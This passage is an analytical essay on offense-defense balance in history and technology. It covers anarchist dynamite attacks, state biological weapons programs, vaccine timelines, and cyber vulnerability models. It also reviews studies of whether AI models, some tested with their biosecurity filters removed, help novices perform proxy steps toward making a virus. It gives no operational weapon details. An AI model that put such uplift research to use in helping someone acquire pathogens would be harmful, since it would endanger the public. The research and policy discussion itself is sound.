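The historian Richard Bach Jensen (2009) estimated in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* that anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (Jensen, 2015) raised this to more than 220 dead and 750 injured, but that count starts in 1878 and includes attacks only alleged to be by anarchists. Even the higher figure averages about six deaths a year.

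Wars of the same period killed far more people than anarchists did. At Omdurman in 1898, Kitchener's army killed more than fifty times as many in a single day, and the First World War killed roughly nine million soldiers. When Barcelona rose against conscription in 1909, the police and army killed at least 200 people while suppressing the revolt, about as many as anarchists had killed in 37 years across the world outside Russia.

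In Russia, by contrast, central authority temporarily collapsed after the revolution of 1905, and political attackers murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907. Jensen cites an estimate that anarchists committed at least half of these murders, which implies at least 2,000 deaths. His later article says only that the worldwide total, including Russia, may exceed 1,000, so the Russian figure is very uncertain.

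Outside Russia, people's fears at the time were out of proportion to the number of deaths. Writers described dynamite in apocalyptic terms, much as Oppenheimer later described the atomic bomb. Newspapers presented unrelated attacks as one worldwide conspiracy. In 1898 the German emperor stayed away from Egypt because he feared the Italian anarchists living there.

The fear had some basis, since anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers between 1894 and 1912. But they used blades and guns. Bombs were less effective than pistols for assassination, though they killed more bystanders. Dynamite therefore contributed little to the killings that most alarmed governments. It mainly endangered ordinary people at random in theaters, cafés and streets.

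### Which responses worked

Britain passed a law against the criminal use of explosives in 1883, sixteen years after Nobel's patent, and Germany, Austria and Belgium had followed by 1886. France and Spain, where the worst bombings of the early 1890s happened, passed their laws against anarchist attacks only in 1892 and 1894. This timing is weak evidence that the earlier laws helped, because Belgium had bombings in the 1890s despite its law, and the attack on the Barcelona procession came two years after Spain's. A law that punishes misuse also does little to keep dynamite away from someone who can buy or steal it from a quarry.

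International police cooperation grew after an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland in September 1898. Governments met in Rome that November for the first international conference on terrorism. The conference achieved little in public, but police officials privately agreed to exchange more information. It also promoted a standard way of describing suspects' faces at a time when most countries did not require passports.

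The British delegate, Sir Howard Vincent, claimed that the conference had prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half. This lull is weak evidence, because anarchists had also killed no national leader for three years between 1894 and 1897, before any conference. In July 1900, an anarchist who had returned from New Jersey shot King Umberto of Italy. Governments reached a further agreement at St. Petersburg in 1904, but Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign it. Jensen found no specific case in which either agreement stopped an attack.

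The case for national intelligence work is stronger. After Umberto's death, Italy sent police officers to hire informers among Italian emigrants in Europe and the Americas. In 1906, Italian police found three bombs near a railway line on which the new king was about to travel. In 1911, they arrested three anarchists, two of whom had come from New York with arms and explosives. But some informers were dangerous. One informer whom the Italian police had dismissed in London bought a revolver with their money and fired at the king of Belgium in 1902. In Barcelona, the authorities paid an informer named Joan Rull to find bombs, some of which he had planted himself.

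Bodyguards also made assassination harder. The American Secret Service took over full-time protection of the president in 1902, after an anarchist shot William McKinley at a public reception. Jensen (2014), in *The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses*, thinks that this protection would very probably have saved McKinley. In 1912, a gunman shot at the Italian king and missed, and an escort on a bicycle overpowered him before he could fire at the king again. But bodyguards could not protect the crowd at a theater or a procession.

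Repression could lead to more violence, as it did after the Barcelona bombing of 1896. The police had no evidence, so the government declared martial law and arrested more than 400 people. Guards tortured prisoners in the fortress of Montjuich, and a secret military court condemned to death five anarchists who were almost certainly innocent. Many historians now think the bomber was a Frenchman who escaped to Argentina. An Italian anarchist, Michele Angiolillo, saw a torture victim's scars in London, then traveled to Spain and killed the prime minister, Antonio Cánovas del Castillo, in August 1897.

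Anarchist attacks in Spain then stopped for more than five years, which complicates the claim that repression only made things worse. Jensen attributes the lull partly to the police, and also to economic recovery, some laws favorable to workers, and shorter sentences for the surviving prisoners. The dictatorships that later took power in Russia, Italy and Spain also suppressed anarchist violence much more effectively than elected governments had. Spain in the 1890s may have had the worst combination, because its government was harsh enough to create martyrs but its police were too weak to find the bombers.

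Italy took another approach after 1900. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated its politics until 1914, gave unions more freedom to organize and strike while expanding the police. He also denied attackers publicity. When he told parliament about the gunman of 1912, he mentioned the man's criminal record but not his anarchism, and an ordinary court sentenced him to thirty years. No revenge attacks followed, and anarchist violence almost disappeared from Italian politics until the war.

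Jensen concludes that such political and social changes, combined with efforts to play down anarchist attacks, best explain why the violence declined in some countries. Spain's experience supports him, because its unions stayed weak and its bombings continued. Britain had few anarchist attacks and the largest labor movement in the world. But Italy changed its policing, labor policy and handling of publicity at about the same time, so we can't tell which change did most to reduce the violence there. Democracy alone did not prevent attacks, since France was more democratic than Italy or Spain when Paris was being bombed.

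### Cronin's thesis and its critics

In *Power to the People*, Cronin distinguishes between closed technologies, which governments or specialists control, and open ones, which anyone can buy and adapt. She argues that violent groups quickly adopt new technologies that are accessible, cheap and simple to use, and that it helps if the weapon is easy to carry and powerful as a symbol. On this view, dynamite spread because it was open, while nuclear weapons stayed with governments because they were closed. Cronin extends the argument to robotics, 3D printing and AI.

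Cronin's other main case is the Kalashnikov rifle. The Soviet Union kept it secret at first, then supplied it to allies and let them make their own. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin presents the rifle as only one cause of this increase. Colonial empires were also breaking up and both superpowers were arming rebels, so it is hard to estimate how much the rifle contributed.

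Reviewing Cronin's theory in Law and colleagues, Deborah Avant points out that nearly all the features that make a technology useful for violence also make it useful for everything else. A government can therefore use Cronin's criteria to identify a dangerous technology without learning how to restrict the harm and keep the benefits. Avant also thinks Cronin pays too little attention to governments that misuse technology themselves. Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, asks why some ideologies inspire violent movements while others remain obscure, which a theory about weapons can't explain.

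Randall Law admires Cronin's book but regrets that it relies on a standard history of terrorism that begins with the anarchists. That history leaves out the violence of the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists after the American Civil War, which Law calls the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century. He doesn't think the omission undermines Cronin's framework. But the campaign does suggest a limit to the framework, because the attackers did most of their killing with ordinary guns and rope, often with the help of local officials.

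Avant also questioned Cronin's choice of dynamite and the Kalashnikov as cases. Cronin replied that she chose them for their unusually large effect on political violence, and had also examined why rival explosives and firearms spread less. Her method can show how a weapon spreads, but not how often an accessible technology leads to serious violence, because both of her main cases did. The anarchist record supports her account of which weapons attackers choose. It gives less support to the idea that access determines the amount of violence, since Britain and Spain both had dynamite but Spain had far more anarchist bombings.

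### Why so few people died

Most people who could have used dynamite to kill a crowd had no wish to. Thousands of miners and quarry workers handled it every day. The Fenians mostly targeted public buildings for their symbolic value, and many anarchists wanted to punish particular officials. Kassel (2009), in *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement of the Late Nineteenth and Early Twentieth Centuries*, notes that many of the movement's leading thinkers disapproved of violence or had mixed views about it. The attackers were often poor and troubled people on the edges of society, and nearly all acted alone or in very small groups.

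The death toll depended heavily on how many people were willing to kill. Attackers in Russia had much the same weapons as those elsewhere, but Russia had about 2,000 political murders a year in 1906 and 1907. These deaths came from a very large number of separate attacks, many of them shootings.

The bombers' lack of skill also saved lives. Their bombs often failed, and some killed the people who made them. Anarchist explosives killed between 52 and 62 people in the United States from July 1914 to September 1920, including eight anarchists whose bombs went off too early.

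Even a bomb that worked in a dense crowd could kill only the people near it. The Wall Street bomb, the deadliest attack anarchists ever carried out, killed 33 people by Jensen's count, so killing 10,000 would have taken about 300 such attacks. Each attack would have needed someone willing to carry it out and would have given the police another chance to catch the bombers.

An attack unrelated to anarchism shows what could happen when the attacker did want to kill as many people as possible. In 1927, a man in Bath, Michigan, spent months hiding hundreds of pounds of explosives under a school. The explosion killed 38 children and several adults, though much of the explosive failed to go off. It was one of the worst attacks an individual had ever carried out, but the death toll was still in the dozens.

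Dynamite's limited blast radius constrained every attacker, whatever he wanted. The shortage of people who wanted to commit mass killings had nothing to do with dynamite, and it could change quickly, as it did in Russia. Whether a lack of skill stopped an attacker depended on both him and the weapon, because easier weapons take less skill to use. A disease that spreads from person to person has no fixed radius, so an attacker who used one could kill far more people without more accomplices.

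## Biological weapons and medical countermeasures

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed perhaps 50 million people, several times the number of soldiers who died in the First World War. Deliberate attacks with disease have killed far fewer, although several governments and at least one wealthy cult spent years developing biological weapons. Scholars disagree about whether such weapons are cheap but unused, or much harder to build than they look.

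### Why the attacker seems to have the advantage

Koblentz judged in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that the balance "strongly favors the attacker". An attacker can choose one disease out of many, along with the time and place, and a small amount of a pathogen can infect many people. Defenders have to prepare for every plausible disease. They may not notice an attack for days, because the early symptoms often resemble those of ordinary illnesses. They then have to identify the cause, find or develop a treatment or vaccine, test it, and get it to the people at risk.

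By Koblentz's figures, developing vaccines against biological weapons cost far more than developing the weapons. A new vaccine typically took eight to ten years and $300–400 million to develop, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three years. American intelligence put the cost of Iraq's entire program at $100–200 million in 1991. Most state programs worked on ten to fifteen agents, and licensed vaccines existed for only two of the most dangerous ones. Developing vaccines for 13 more at $350 million each would cost about $4.6 billion, some 30 times as much as Iraq's program. The defender would still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to people, and the attacker could choose a disease that none of them covered.

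These figures compare the cost of defense with the cost of having a program, not the cost of a successful attack. Iraq never used its biological weapons, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. Koblentz also cites a 1969 United Nations study that put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometer at $1 with biological weapons and $2,000 with conventional ones, but he notes that nobody knows how the study arrived at those numbers.

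Defenders also have some advantages. Unlike with a bomb, people can be immune to a disease before an attack, for instance through vaccination. Most infections take several days to cause symptoms, which leaves time to treat people if doctors recognize the attack early. The attacker also depends heavily on surprise, so good intelligence about a weapon can greatly reduce the harm it does.

### The state programs and the 1972 convention

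Japan is the only country known to have used modern biological weapons on a large scale. Its army's Unit 731, based near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. From 1940, Japanese forces spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns. Estimates of the deaths vary from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, partly because epidemics were already common in wartime China. In 1942, the attacks reportedly also sickened thousands of Japanese soldiers and killed about 1,700. After the war, the United States protected the unit's leaders from prosecution in return for their data.

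The United States ran its own biological weapons program from 1943 until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. Officials said publicly that the weapons were unpredictable and had little military use. Koblentz points out that they also worried about how easily other countries could get them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from a cheap weapon that could make weaker countries more dangerous.

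The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, but it had no system for checking compliance. Weapons programs use much the same equipment and skills as vaccine research and industry, so an inspector may not be able to tell them apart. Governments negotiated over inspections for years, until the United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001. American officials said the inspections would be too weak to catch cheating but intrusive enough to expose commercial and military secrets.

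The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit military responsibility until 1992. Scientists who then investigated found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

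Secrecy also made biological weapons less useful to their owners, because a government cannot deter an enemy with weapons it denies having. Koblentz therefore concluded that they do not bring the deterrent benefits of nuclear weapons. He expected them to appeal mainly to states and groups that wanted to overturn the existing order.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and attempted several attacks. In 1993, members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and later tests identified a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult did more harm with a chemical weapon. In 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

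In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. The spores killed five people and infected 17 others. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days, and estimates of the total damage exceed $1 billion. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's main biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker learned his skills in a defensive program. However, a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

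| Event | Known harm to people |
|---|---|
| Japanese attacks in China, 1940s | Tens to hundreds of thousands dead; very uncertain |
| Sverdlovsk accident, 1979 | At least 66 dead |
| Food poisoning by a religious group in Oregon, 1984 | 751 ill; none dead |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, 1990–95 | None known |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 others infected |

### Why so many programs disappointed

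In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, Adalja (2015) recalled that audiences at his lectures almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack with biological weapons if they were so easy to make. He had no answer that satisfied him until he read the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that building a weapon takes not only information and expertise but also good organization and management of the people involved. She found the same obstacles in the large American and Soviet programs and in the smaller efforts of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Her 2014 book, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, has a chapter title that summarizes the American program as "scientific progress, operational failure".

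Much of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can't fully put into words. She describes a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that received detailed instructions for making an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. The staff could not make it work until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, five in all, and the final weapon differed from the original.

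Some tacit knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when its members separate. Secret programs have particular trouble building such knowledge because secrecy measures also stop staff from learning from one another. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore thinks inspections can slow a program even when they fail to detect it, because the people running it may stop work, move equipment or destroy material for fear of discovery.

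Her evidence is stronger for the claim that biological weapons are difficult than for the claim that they are impossible. The Stepnogorsk plant succeeded after five years, with the resources of a superpower. The lack of large attacks also does not show that nobody could have carried one out, because governments may not have wanted to. Cross and Carus (2025) consider how much a government's decision to adopt such weapons depends on technology and how much on other factors, such as military usefulness and bureaucracy.

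Koblentz acknowledged that the technical obstacles were not trivial but thought a group could overcome them with the right materials, skills and equipment. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the skills are the hardest of these to get. In *Living Weapons* (2009), Koblentz also examined the obstacles that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had faced, but he still expected biological weapons to threaten international security until defenses and detection improved.

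Both scholars could be right. Suppose a program costs $150 million but only one in ten produces a working weapon, so each working weapon costs $1.5 billion on average. That is still about a third of the cost of developing the 13 vaccines. The attacker would still have a cost advantage even if Ouagrham-Gormley were right about the difficulty. But a terrorist group can't pay for ten programs, so the difficulty may matter more to it than the cost ratio.

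### How quickly medicine has responded

Vaccination took nearly two centuries to eradicate smallpox. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the disease still killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, the World Health Organization began an intensified eradication campaign, which cost about $300 million. Health workers looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case, which required far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

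Countries then stopped routine vaccination. This saved a great deal of money, but it left most people alive today with no immunity to smallpox, which makes the virus more dangerous as a weapon. The Soviet Union, which had first proposed the eradication program, was among the countries that worked on a smallpox weapon.

The annual death rate from all infectious diseases in the United States also fell, from about 800 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980. More than half of this decline came before 1938, when antibiotics were not yet in general use and vaccines existed for only a few diseases. Cleaner water, better sewers, safer food and less crowded housing probably explain much of it.

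Before 2020, a new vaccine usually took ten years or more to develop. The mumps vaccine, licensed in 1967, was famous for taking only about four. Researchers identified HIV more than forty years ago and still have no vaccine against it. COVID-19 vaccines were developed much faster.

| Step | Date | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
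| First volunteer receives a vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Large trials of the first two mRNA vaccines begin | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Britain authorizes the first of them | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half the world's people have had at least one dose | About November 2021 | About 660 |

Researchers designed one of the Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so nearly all the time went into testing and manufacturing. They had already studied related viruses and mRNA vaccines for years. Governments paid companies to build up production before the trials finished, and the virus was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough cases to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A vaccine for a disease unlike any that researchers had studied might take much longer.

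Distributing the COVID-19 vaccines took about as long as developing them. Countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths when Britain authorized the first vaccine and about 5 million by November 2021, so about 70% of the reported deaths came after authorization. Many of those would have happened even with faster distribution. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Even so, researchers estimate that the vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year.

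### Defenses that do not depend on the disease

A vaccine protects against one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker can get around it by choosing a different disease. Clean air, protective equipment and early detection work against many diseases, including ones that nobody has identified. They therefore remove much of the advantage an attacker gets from choosing the disease.

Slowing the spread of a contagious disease also has a compounding effect. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air and masks prevent 40% of infections, each person infects 1.2 others and the tenth round has about six cases. If they prevent more than half, the outbreak shrinks.

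Early detection makes an outbreak easier to contain. If cases double every week, finding the outbreak four weeks earlier leaves one-sixteenth as many people to trace and treat. In 2003, health workers stopped SARS, a respiratory disease that killed 774 people, without a vaccine by finding and isolating patients. COVID-19 was harder to contain because people often passed it on before they had symptoms.

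The measures against COVID-19 also suppressed influenza, although they were not designed to. The United States recorded one child's death from influenza in the winter of 2020–21, compared with 199 the winter before. This is strong evidence that general defenses can work, but because the measures included closing schools and canceling travel, it is weak evidence that masks and clean air would be enough by themselves.

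Koblentz thought buildings with filtered air were promising because they could protect people continuously, without anyone having to detect an attack first. Few such buildings existed outside the military because they were expensive. Masks are cheaper, but people find them uncomfortable to wear for long periods and may not know when they need them.

General defenses also have to be in place before an outbreak, but governments lose interest between emergencies. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity over nearly thirty years.

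### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that, according to one study, offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and AI may increase it. The study is a 2025 paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes the five differences it identifies between attackers and defenders. Four favor the attacker:

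- Pathogens spread faster than defenders can produce vaccines.
- Attack costs less than defense.
- Defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and an attacker needs only one.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.

The fifth favors defenders, who have more money, better equipment and open access to science.

Counting four reasons against one doesn't show how large the attacker's advantage is. Several of the reasons are also close to those Koblentz gave in 2003, so the study adds limited independent support. Aum Shinrikyo only partly fits the point about failure. The police did not stop the cult after its early failures, but its repeated attempts never produced a working biological weapon.

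AI could change this if it supplied the skills that such groups have lacked. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI has already made the knowledge barrier to biological weapons "collapse." Test results give some reason for concern. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also cite an Anthropic study in which AI without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect.

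Ouagrham-Gormley replies that written answers are only explicit knowledge, and that a beginner may not be able to spot errors in them or adapt them to a particular laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modeled the steps of making a virus, using safe materials. Everyone could search the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

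Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

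The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners at that time, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results also offer some evidence for both sides of the debate about tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did not succeed more often. These findings fit Ouagrham-Gormley's view. But more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. Five of them finished all three core tasks.

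Finishing those tasks is a long way from building a weapon. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models dated from summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn that newer biology tools make fewer errors and that the study's results should not be used as a worst-case estimate.

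The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. They can recognize a wrong answer and know what to ask next, so AI may help them more than it helps beginners. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack by an individual in recent decades came from an expert. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or gives novices new abilities.

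AI may also speed up the search for vaccines and help detect outbreaks, but better vaccine designs alone would have saved little time in 2020. Other proposals try to stop misuse earlier, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 specialized biological AI tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal to give only legitimate scientists access to the biological data most open to misuse. But academic researchers publish much of this data so that others can use it to cure diseases, and restricting access could slow that work.

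## Cyber tools: exploiting flaws and repairing them

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas getting a COVID-19 vaccine to half the world's people took about a year. Even so, most officials and scholars have long believed that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace.

A cyberattack uses computers and networks to steal information, interrupt a service or damage equipment. Many attacks rely on a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the system's owner never intended. Developers repair vulnerabilities with updates called patches. A vulnerability that the developers don't yet know about is called a zero day, because they have had no days to repair it.

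### Why attackers seemed to have the advantage

A large program contains many flaws. The defender has to find and repair all of them, while the attacker may need only one. Attacks also look cheap, because one person can launch them from a laptop and copy the tools for free. Establishing who was responsible can take months, which makes it harder to deter attacks by threatening punishment.

Each of these points has weaknesses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a survey of the debate, notes that published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million. Investigators have also identified many attackers with high confidence, often from habits such as reusing the same malicious software.

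Smythe argues in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* that American military leaders and policymakers came to believe that offense has the advantage partly because they did not distinguish between different kinds of attack. Stealing files or interrupting a website is fairly easy, but degrading an opponent's systems takes much more skill, and Smythe thinks the costs and benefits of that kind of attack favor the defender.

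Jervis's question of whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones is especially hard to answer in cyberspace. A government may break into a rival's network only to learn what attacks the rival is planning, but the rival can't tell this from preparation for an attack. A Cato Institute commentary goes further and calls the distinction "entirely empty", citing the American policy of "defending forward" in other countries' networks. That seems too strong, since patching one's own software threatens nobody.

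### Slayton's objection and the case of Stuxnet

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) objected to any claim about the balance in cyberspace as a whole. She compared the value of an operation minus its cost for each side, and argued that the result depends on the particular adversaries, their goals and their skills. In a shorter version for policymakers, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she accepted that complex software helps attackers because it has more flaws. But she thought most successful attacks worked because the attackers had simple goals and the defenders had managed their systems badly.

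Good management can remove much of the attacker's advantage. A developer can check for common errors before releasing a program, and the organization using it can scan its systems and install updates. Defenders also have full access to their own computers, while attackers have to work from the few points they can reach.

Slayton tested her argument on Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it. Stuxnet used four zero days in the Windows operating system, but Slayton thought the largest expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges without being noticed, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers ran them, including how they controlled the pressure inside. Engineers often pass on such knowledge only in person, which is why Soviet scientists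 had to travel to Stepnogorsk to make their anthrax process work. Attackers therefore need spies as well as hackers to collect it.

Slayton concluded that Stuxnet had probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it had delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The attacker-to-defender cost ratio was therefore well above 1, which favors defense. But both sides valued the nuclear program at much more than either of them spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs $100 million, defending against it costs $20 million, and the attacker values the expected delay at $500 million. The cost ratio is 5, but the attack is still worth making. She therefore warned that high costs would not stop a determined enemy from attacking power stations and other infrastructure.

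Stuxnet is a single case, and her comparison rests on estimates because both governments kept their spending secret. The comparison is better evidence that physical sabotage was expensive than that Iran's defenses were good, because the malware did reach the centrifuges. A second, similar attack might also cost less, since the attackers would already have the people and some of the tools.

### Cyber operations in the war in Ukraine

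Ukraine had been a target of cyberattacks for years before the full-scale invasion of 2022. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers, but workers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. In June 2017, a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

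Many people therefore expected cyberattacks to play a large part in the invasion. On the first morning, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. In December 2023, an attack on Ukraine's largest mobile operator cut off service to about 24 million customers, many of them for days. Neither attack changed the front line much. To damage the power grid, Russia relied mainly on missiles and drones, which destroyed equipment that nobody could restart by hand.

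Lohn takes the war in Ukraine as some support for the view that cyberattacks are less useful to an invader than people had believed. He also reports the suggestion that Russia's hackers had too little time to prepare. Getting into a network and learning how it works can take months, and few commanders tell their hackers about an invasion that far ahead. Ukraine had also improved its defenses after the earlier attacks and had help from foreign companies and governments. We can't tell from the war which of these reasons mattered most, and we can learn little from it about espionage, because successful spying leaves no visible damage.

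### Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model

Slayton treated skill as something each organization has or lacks, but AI could make both attackers and defenders much better at finding flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to the balance when both sides increase their investments together. They treated an attacker's expected success as a function, F(A, D), of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. Doubling both investments can change who wins, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

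The first example is a hypothetical invasion across a border with ten passes. At most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each pass, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker sends full groups of 1,000 to as many passes as it can.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each pass | Passes attacked | Attackers who get through |
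|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | None |

The two armies are the same size in every row. As both grow, more attackers get through at first, because a small defending army leaves gaps. A larger one fills the gaps, and eventually nobody gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

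They illustrate it with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so it had to spread its troops along the coast. With far more troops on both sides, Germany might have held every likely beach, while the Allies would have had little room to land their extra men because their beaches were already crowded. With far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything. This is a thought experiment about a single battle, but a more detailed model of land warfare, which Biddle and colleagues built in 1991, predicts the same pattern.

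The simple version of the model assumes that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, but on the Western Front in 1914–18, reserves arriving by train were one of the defenders' main advantages. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to this and their other assumptions did not alter the basic pattern.

### The same model applied to software

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each has a chance x of finding any particular flaw. The defender repairs the flaws it finds. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has a probability of x(1 − x). The expected number of useful flaws is therefore 100x(1 − x).

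If x is 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws on average, the defender has found one of those ten, and nine are left. If x is 0.5, the attacker finds 50, and 25 are left. If x is 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has found 81 of them, so the number left falls back to nine.

| Chance of each side finding a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
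|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The last column matters most when an attacker needs only one flaw. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires both sides to find 99.99% of the flaws. A defender can therefore still be unsafe well past the point where growth starts to help it.

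Attack also takes less effort than defense until the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each takes the same effort to find. If the defender has found and repaired 50, half of the flaws the attacker finds will still be unrepaired, so the attacker needs to find only two to expect one that works. The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's is then 2/50, or 0.04. If the defender has found 90, the attacker needs ten and the ratio is 0.11. The ratio reaches about 1 only when the defender has found 99 and the attacker has to find all 100.

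The computer scientist Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones. In the model, that is true while both sides find very few. If each finds 1% of the flaws, the defender's work removes only 1% of the flaws the attacker has found. Searching becomes much more valuable as the defender finds a larger share.

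More investment does not eventually help defenders against every kind of attack. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, on average two of ten missiles get through, or 20 of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the sky with enough interceptors to block every path. They think full coverage is plausible but far from certain with swarms of drones, which can hover and coordinate. Whether more investment eventually helps defenders therefore has to be established separately for each kind of attack, including any other danger from AI.

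### Where the assumptions matter

The calculation for software assumes that there is a set number of flaws to find, that the defender repairs each one immediately after finding it, that nobody adds new code, and that the two sides search independently.

New code is probably the most important omission, because faster searching helps the defender only if it keeps ahead of faster programming. Suppose a company's updates add 20 flaws a month, and each month its engineers find and repair half of the flaws present. The number left settles at 20, because 20 old flaws and 20 new ones make 40, and the engineers repair 20 of them. If AI triples the amount of new code and so adds 60 flaws a month, the engineers have to find and repair 75% of the flaws present each month to keep the number left at 20.

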